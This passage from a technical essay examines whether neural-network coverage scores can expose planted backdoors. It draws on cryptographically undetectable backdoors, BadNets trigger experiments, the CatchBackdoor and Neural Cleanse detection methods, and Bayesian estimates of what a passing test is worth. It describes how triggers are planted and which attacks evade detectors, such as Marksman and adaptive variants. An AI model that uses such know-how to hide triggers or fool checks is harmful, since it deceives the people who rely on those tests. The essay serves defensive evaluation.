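Their stronger result removes even that clue. The first kind of network has one hidden layer of neurons that compute cosines. The trainer gives this layer random weights and trains only the output weights. An honest trainer draws the random weights from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret pattern, and otherwise follows the training procedure exactly. Adding the secret pattern to any input reverses the sign of the hidden neurons' outputs.

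Suppose three hidden neurons with cosine activations output 0.6, −0.2 and 0.9, and the output weights are 1, 2 and 1. The total is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.1, and the network predicts the class for positive totals. Adding the trigger pattern to the input changes the neurons' outputs to about −0.6, 0.2 and −0.9, which makes the total about −1.1, so the network predicts the other class. All three neurons take part in the response, and each output is an ordinary value for a cosine, so there is no separate trigger neuron that a coverage report could reveal.

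The proof for cosine networks assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and they are the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The second kind of network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random weights. Its proof assumes that it is hard to detect a planted clique, which is a group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph. Under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

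The consequence for coverage follows directly. Let S be any coverage score that a computer can calculate efficiently, using tests that somebody chose without the key, and let t be any threshold. Then the difference

|P(S > t for a backdoored network) − P(S > t for an honest network)|

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the network's size. If it didn't, calculating S and comparing it with t would be an efficient way to detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. The argument doesn't depend on what the score counts. It applies to neurons, pairs, paths, covariances and any efficient criterion that somebody may invent later. A backdoored network may well reach 100% coverage, but an honest one is just as likely to.

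The theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay random, whereas practical networks have many layers, all adjusted by training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training. The guarantee applies as networks grow, so it doesn't rule out a successful brute-force search on a small one. It also no longer holds once the tester has both a triggered input and its clean version, because the difference between them is the key.

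The attacker must also control the random weights, which someone who only poisons the training data doesn't. Kaneko tested this limit on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the model could learn the rule from poisoned examples, a defender could too. With a cryptographically hard rule, both the defender and the attack failed. The experiment concerns working out the trigger rule from labelled examples. Kaneko notes that detecting whether a model has a backdoor is a different problem, so the result doesn't show that a coverage score would reveal a poisoned model.

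Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a defence in which the client supplies the random numbers for training and requires the trainer to prove cryptographically that the training used them. The client doesn't have to examine the finished network. Such proofs currently take much more computing than the training itself, and they don't help a client who also relies on the trainer to decide how to build the network.

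## What coverage scores show on models with a known backdoor

Most attackers use much cruder backdoors than the ones Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, so a coverage score could still expose an ordinary backdoor. Very few researchers have tested this by planting a trigger in a network and checking whether the scores change.

### Triggered images in the test suite

Usman and colleagues used the BadNets method to plant a trigger in a digit classifier. They put a white square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images so that the network would learn to classify any digit with the square as a 7. The trained network correctly classified 98.63% of ordinary test images but only 10.38% of triggered ones. Since about a tenth of the test images are sevens, for which 7 is the right answer, the network must have misclassified almost all the other triggered digits.

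They then drew 1,000 clean test images at random and calculated 14 coverage scores. Next they recalculated the scores with 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the images replaced by triggered ones. They ran everything five times and averaged the results. The test suite always contained 1,000 images, so a change in size can't explain any rise in the scores.

| Change as the triggered share grew | Measures |
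|---|---|
| Rose | KMNC with 10 and with 1,000 slices, NBC, SNAC, top-1,000 coverage |
| Fell | Top-10 coverage, NC at threshold 0.5, sign-value and value-sign coverage |
| Hardly changed | NC at thresholds 0.2 and 0.75 |
| Stayed at 100% | NC at threshold 0, value-value coverage |
| Stayed at 0% | Sign-sign coverage |

Four of the five measures that rose use an activation profile. A score can fall because each triggered image replaces a clean one that may have covered more.

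The clean tests alone brought NC at threshold 0 and value-value coverage to 100%. P1 was therefore true under both measures, because the tests had exercised every element, but the network still contained a backdoor that worked almost every time. A tester who relied on either score would have wrongly concluded that the network had no backdoor.

The main results make it hard to tell how large the rises were, because Usman and colleagues divided each measure's changes by the difference between its largest and smallest change. A rise from 50.0% to 50.1% can therefore look the same as a rise from 0% to 50%. For SNAC, their counts of how many images met each obligation are more informative. No neuron exceeded its upper limit on more than about one image when the suite had only clean images, but one did so on about 65 images when the suite included 100 triggered images. The average over all neurons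 was only 0.07 images, so at most about 7% of the neurons can have exceeded their limits.

This supports P2 for this trigger, because a small group of neurons responded to it more strongly than to anything in the clean images. The paper doesn't specify which data the profile came from, but it was presumably clean training data, since the 600 triggered training images would have raised the limits.

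Usman and colleagues also tested adversarial images on a second network with the same architecture and no planted trigger. With 100 of these images in the suite, the average SNAC count rose to 0.68, about ten times the figure for triggered images. The adversarial images were strongly altered: each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, a rise in SNAC would give a tester no particular reason to suspect a trigger.

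The more basic limitation is that every suite with a raised score already contained the trigger. Anyone who has triggered images and their correct labels can count errors instead. Accuracy fell from 98.52% to 97.70% with ten triggered images in the suite, and to 89.60% with 100. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has only the suite without triggered images. On clean images, the poisoned and unpoisoned networks had almost the same SNAC counts. The neuron that exceeded its limit most often did so on an average of 1.0 images in the poisoned network and 0.8 in the unpoisoned one, and the averages over all neurons rounded to zero in both.

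The experiment also lacks two controls. Usman and colleagues don't report what happens when a clean network receives the same triggered images, so the scores might have risen because no digit normally has a white square in the corner. They also didn't give the poisoned network an equally unusual but harmless pattern, such as a square in a different corner. Ren and colleagues used this kind of control with altered texts and found that most of the rise in coverage came from novelty.

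### The same trigger in a clean network

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran the first of these controls in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network processes its input in steps and carries a memory from one step to the next. Their digit classifiers were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common recurrent type, and processed each image one row of pixels at a time, in 28 steps. They trained one on clean data and poisoned another by the BadNets method. Accuracy on clean images was 99.1% for the clean network and 98.7% for the poisoned one. The poisoned network assigned the attacker's label to all the triggered images, while the clean one assigned it to 9.5% of them, about the share to expect from a network unaffected by the trigger.

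They designed three coverage measures for this kind of network:

- Boundary coverage requires the network, at each step, to keep an unusually large share of its old memory.
- Step-wise coverage requires a large change in the network's short-term memory at each step.
- Temporal coverage follows the short-term memory across many steps. It divides the curve into five segments and classifies each as low, medium or high, which gives 3^5 = 243 possible patterns. The score is the share of patterns that the tests produce.

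For three digits, the researchers measured the coverage of the training images, then added either clean or triggered test images. Each cell below gives step-wise coverage, then temporal coverage.

| Network and digit | Training images only | Clean test images added | Triggered test images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 0 | 25%, 16% | 25%, 17% | 25%, 17% |
| Clean, 6 | 18%, 30% | 18%, 30% | 18%, 30% |
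| Clean, 9 | 29%, 22% | 29%, 22% | 29%, 22% |
| Poisoned, 0 | 18%, 30% | 18%, 30% | 25%, 33% |
| Poisoned, 6 | 18%, 60% | 18%, 60% | 21%, 63% |
| Poisoned, 9 | 18%, 27% | 18%, 27% | 21%, 29% |

In the clean network, triggered images added no more coverage than clean ones. In the poisoned network, triggered images raised both scores for all three digits, while boundary coverage stayed the same. The trigger was equally novel visually in both cases, so that novelty can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence here that a backdoor itself can change a coverage score.

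The effect is small, though. The step-wise scores are consistent with 28 obligations, one per row of pixels. In that case, the triggered images would have met two new obligations for the digit 0 and one each for 6 and 9. The comparison also involves only one network of each kind. The poisoned network never received a different harmless pattern, so it may have become sensitive to anything unusual in that part of the image.

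Coverage scores measured without triggered images do not show which network is poisoned. Temporal coverage for the digit 6 was 60% in the poisoned network and 30% in the clean one, but step-wise coverage was the same in both. For the digit 9, boundary coverage was 7% in the poisoned network and 32% in the clean one, while for the digit 0 it was 39% in both. Some of these differences are far larger than the two to seven points that the trigger added. Training a network twice could easily produce such differences, and a tester with a single network would have nothing to compare it with.

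Huang and colleagues write that their experiment confirms only that their measures are sensitive to triggered inputs when the network has already been attacked. They add that more accurate detection would need refined measures, perhaps ones that use some knowledge of the backdoor. Their software can also generate tests, but in their experiments with generated tests they counted adversarial examples and didn't examine whether the software can discover a trigger. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper about the software, reports no results on backdoors.

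### Searching for a trigger

A tester can also use coverage to decide which inputs to try next. This relies on coverage much less than treating a score as proof does, because anyone can run an input the search finds and see the network misbehave, even if coverage is a poor measure. If the search finds no such input, the tester has learned only that this search failed.

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a fuzzing search in which neuron coverage helps decide which altered inputs to keep, but only a written specification determines what counts as a failure.

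A search can raise coverage greatly without finding many more failures. Huang and colleagues generated 10,000 altered digit images at random, then another 10,000 with a method that selects the inputs closest to meeting an unmet obligation. Step-wise coverage was 52% with the first method and 100% with the second. The number of adversarial examples rose only from 226 to 244, although they came from 32 starting images instead of 18.

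CatchBackdoor, by Jin and colleagues, uses the network's internal activity in a more targeted way. It doesn't try to cover every neuron. It looks for the few neurons that have the most influence on the network's predictions, in these steps:

1. Run an image through the network. In each layer, pick the few neurons (three by default) whose activations have the greatest influence on the prediction error, as measured by gradients. Together they form the image's path.
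2. Increase the influence of the neurons on this path, work out the path again, and repeat about 30 times.
3. Take the neurons that appeared most often as the suspected trigger path.
4. Use gradients to work out which changes to the pixels would affect that path most, and add these changes to the image at half strength.
5. Repeat this for several hundred images. If more than half of the altered images receive the same label, treat the network as backdoored.

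The method relies on searches from different images tending to end on similar paths in a poisoned network. In a digit classifier, the overlap between the path the search found and the path of real triggered images settled at about 0.6 (1 means identical) after 35 rounds. The overlap was about the same when the search started from random noise, so the tester may not need any clean images.

Jin and colleagues tested CatchBackdoor against 11 kinds of attack on seven image classifiers, and it flagged the poisoned networks in every combination they tried. Some margins were narrow. For one attack designed to escape detection, 54.8% of the altered images received the same label in VGG-16, a large photograph classifier, just above the 50% threshold for flagging a network. In a test with 50 clean and 50 poisoned networks, the clean ones stayed below that threshold.

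Neural Cleanse, an older method, uses no record of neurons. For each label, Wang and colleagues look for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to images of every other label. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, they treat that patch as a reconstruction of the trigger. This works well only if the real trigger is small. In Jin and colleagues' comparison on digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, Neural Cleanse missed triggers of 10 by 10 pixels and larger. CatchBackdoor still flagged the network when the trigger measured 22 by 22 pixels, more than half the image, although the share of altered images with the same label fell to 56.2%.

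CatchBackdoor assumes that the attacker has a single target label. Jin and colleagues also tested attacks that send each class to a different label, and the method still detected them by searching for a separate path for each target. But it missed Marksman, an attack that lets the attacker choose any target label when using the trigger. They suggest this is probably because Marksman creates several paths, so the search doesn't settle on one. They also built two attacks to defeat their own method, one making the influence of important neurons more even and the other making it closer to their influence on clean images. CatchBackdoor detected both, but an attacker with more time might find a way to evade it.

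This is promising evidence for searches that use a network's internals, but not for coverage scores, because CatchBackdoor does not measure what share of the network the tests exercised. Its result comes from the labels that the network gives to altered images.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong

P3, the premise that exercising the element would reveal the misbehaviour, depends on an oracle, meaning a person or rule that can identify a wrong output. Without one, a search could produce the complete trigger and the backdoor would still go undetected.

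The simplest rule is that a slightly altered image should keep the original's label. Huang and colleagues apply it only within a set distance of a labelled image, and they intend that distance to be too small for people to see the difference. They use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to a black background gives a distance of √16 = 4, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives √7.84 = 2.8. With a limit of 3, the software would report an error caused by the faint noise but ignore one caused by the square, even though a digit with a white square in the corner is still plainly the same digit.

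If the tester drops the distance limit, a person has to label many of the generated inputs. Guo and colleagues point out that such labels are expensive and take a lot of work, which is why a line of research tries to reduce the number of tests that need them. Some inputs have no correct label. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a poisoned digit classifier read random noise as a 2. A person couldn't mark that output wrong, and still couldn't if the search then changed it to the attacker's label.

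Other models can act as the oracle, as in DeepXplore, but only if they don't share the trigger. Suppose a tester compares three sign classifiers, two of them trained on the same poisoned photographs. Those two classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, and the third classifies it as a stop sign. The tester notices the disagreement, but a majority vote would identify the only clean model as the faulty one.

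CatchBackdoor and Neural Cleanse don't need a correct label for each altered input because they look for a pattern across many of them. If similar changes move hundreds of different images into the same class, most of those classifications must be wrong. But the pattern has to come from deliberately altered inputs. Wang and colleagues checked whether a network's ordinary errors lean towards the attacker's label, and this check consistently failed to expose one of their backdoored models, a traffic-sign classifier.

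A pattern of this kind doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Jin and colleagues ran CatchBackdoor and two other methods on 200 age and gender classifiers downloaded from a public collection, and all three methods flagged the same three models as likely to contain a backdoor. Nobody knows whether an attacker was responsible, and they note that a network can develop such a weakness naturally. The cause may not matter much when deciding whether to use the model, since an input that reliably forces one answer is a fault either way, but it matters a good deal if the finding leads someone to accuse the supplier.

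P3 can also fail by chance. Usman and colleagues' trigger makes the model answer 7, which is correct for about one digit in ten. If a search adds the white square to one randomly chosen digit, there is a 10% chance that the digit is a seven and the answer is correct. With three random digits, the chance that all three are sevens falls to about 0.1%. Testers can therefore reduce this problem with little extra work by trying each unusual change on several images.

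A test might activate the right neuron too weakly to change the model's answer, as a partly bright corner pixel might in the invented example. This case is harder to deal with because the neuron would still count as covered under SNAC, so the tester would have no reason to look at it again.

### How much a pass should change the estimate

A coverage result can be weak evidence without being worthless, and it is possible to put a number on its weight. Let p be the probability that a network has a backdoor before the test, b the share of backdoored networks that pass, and c the share of clean networks that pass. After a pass, the probability is

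p × b / (p × b + (1 − p) × c).

The ratio b/c, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much a pass changes the estimate. If it is 1, a pass changes nothing.

Suppose a buyer thinks one network in a hundred has a backdoor, and 98% of clean networks pass the coverage test. Since the tests contain no triggers, backdoored networks might pass almost as often, say 97% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.99% (0.0097 / (0.0097 + 0.9702)).

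Coverage is far more useful for finding a branch planted in ordinary code, because the branch shows up as a line that no test ran. If only 10% of backdoored programs passed, a pass would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.10%. The middle row of the table assumes that half the attackers know about the test and produce networks that pass as often as clean ones.

| Share of backdoored systems that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
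|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 54% | 0.55% | 19% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 31% |

These percentages are invented, but they show how much the value of a failure as evidence depends on b. In the first row, a failure is almost as uninformative as a pass. In the last row, a failure makes a backdoor a serious possibility, although an innocent explanation is still more likely.

Running more weak tests hardly helps. A buyer would need about 223 independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.98, to equal a single pass of the strong test. Coverage measures are also far from independent, since NC, KMNC and SNAC all summarise the same activations, so once a network has passed one of them, passing another adds little evidence.

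The experiments so far don't provide a real value for b. Huang and colleagues compared one clean network with one poisoned one, and Usman and colleagues didn't run their triggered suites on a clean network. Researchers could estimate b by training many networks of both kinds and running the same clean test suite on all of them. If the true pass rates were 98% and 10%, twenty networks of each kind would be more than enough to detect the difference. Distinguishing 98% from 97% would take nearly 4,000 of each for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, but a difference that small would have no practical use.

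The same calculation applies to a search such as CatchBackdoor. If it caught all 50 poisoned networks in an experiment, its miss rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.06%, a much larger drop than a coverage pass gives. But this holds only for attacks like those in the experiment. For Marksman, which the method missed, finding nothing would lower the probability very little.

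An attacker can choose the backdoor after reading about the test, so b also depends on who the attackers are. A value of b measured on published attacks would probably be too low for a well-informed attacker.

### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can include a high coverage score in a safety case, as long as the claim is about the tests. An honest claim might be, "We ran 10,000 labelled images without known triggers. The network misclassified 130 of them, and the images reached 95% of the ten-slice obligations." The developer should also state which neurons the score counts, how they set any threshold, and which data supplied the activation profile, since each can change the score considerably.

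A reader may reasonably infer from this that the tests were fairly varied. But the developer can't claim that the network has no hidden trigger, or even that a trigger is much less likely than before. With the first set of percentages above, the probability of a trigger would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point.

A coverage gap shows only that no test activated a particular neuron, or that no test reached a particular part of its range. Clean networks have many such gaps, so a gap isn't evidence of tampering. The developer can still investigate it by looking at the training images that activate the neuron most strongly, or by constructing inputs that activate it and checking the network's answers on several different images.

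The developer can also remove a neuron that stayed at zero in every test. Removing it doesn't change the network's output on any of those tests, and it disables any trigger that depended on that neuron. The developer can then truthfully say they have removed the neuron, much as an aviation developer removes code that serves no requirement, without working out what it was for. But the neuron may have had a legitimate purpose that the tests missed, and triggers that share neurons with normal behaviour can survive, as they did with Fine-Pruning.

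Some gaps are more useful as alarms while the system is running. In Usman and colleagues' network, an alarm on the neuron that responded most strongly would have gone off for about 65 of the 100 triggered images and roughly one clean image in 1,000. A developer wouldn't know in advance which neuron to watch, so the alarm would have to cover all of them and would go off more often on harmless inputs. Its thresholds would also have to be set using clean data. A developer could claim in a safety case that such an alarm detects unusual activity with a measured rate of false alarms, but not that every trigger sets it off.

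To argue that a backdoor is unlikely, the developer needs other evidence, such as records of where the data and weights came from and the results of searches for triggers, with a list of the attacks those searches can and can't find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a US government research programme on backdoors, calls for defences at every stage of the AI supply chain. It also concludes that finding and removing backdoors is still difficult and needs further research, so a developer can't yet complete this part of a safety case by citing a standard test.
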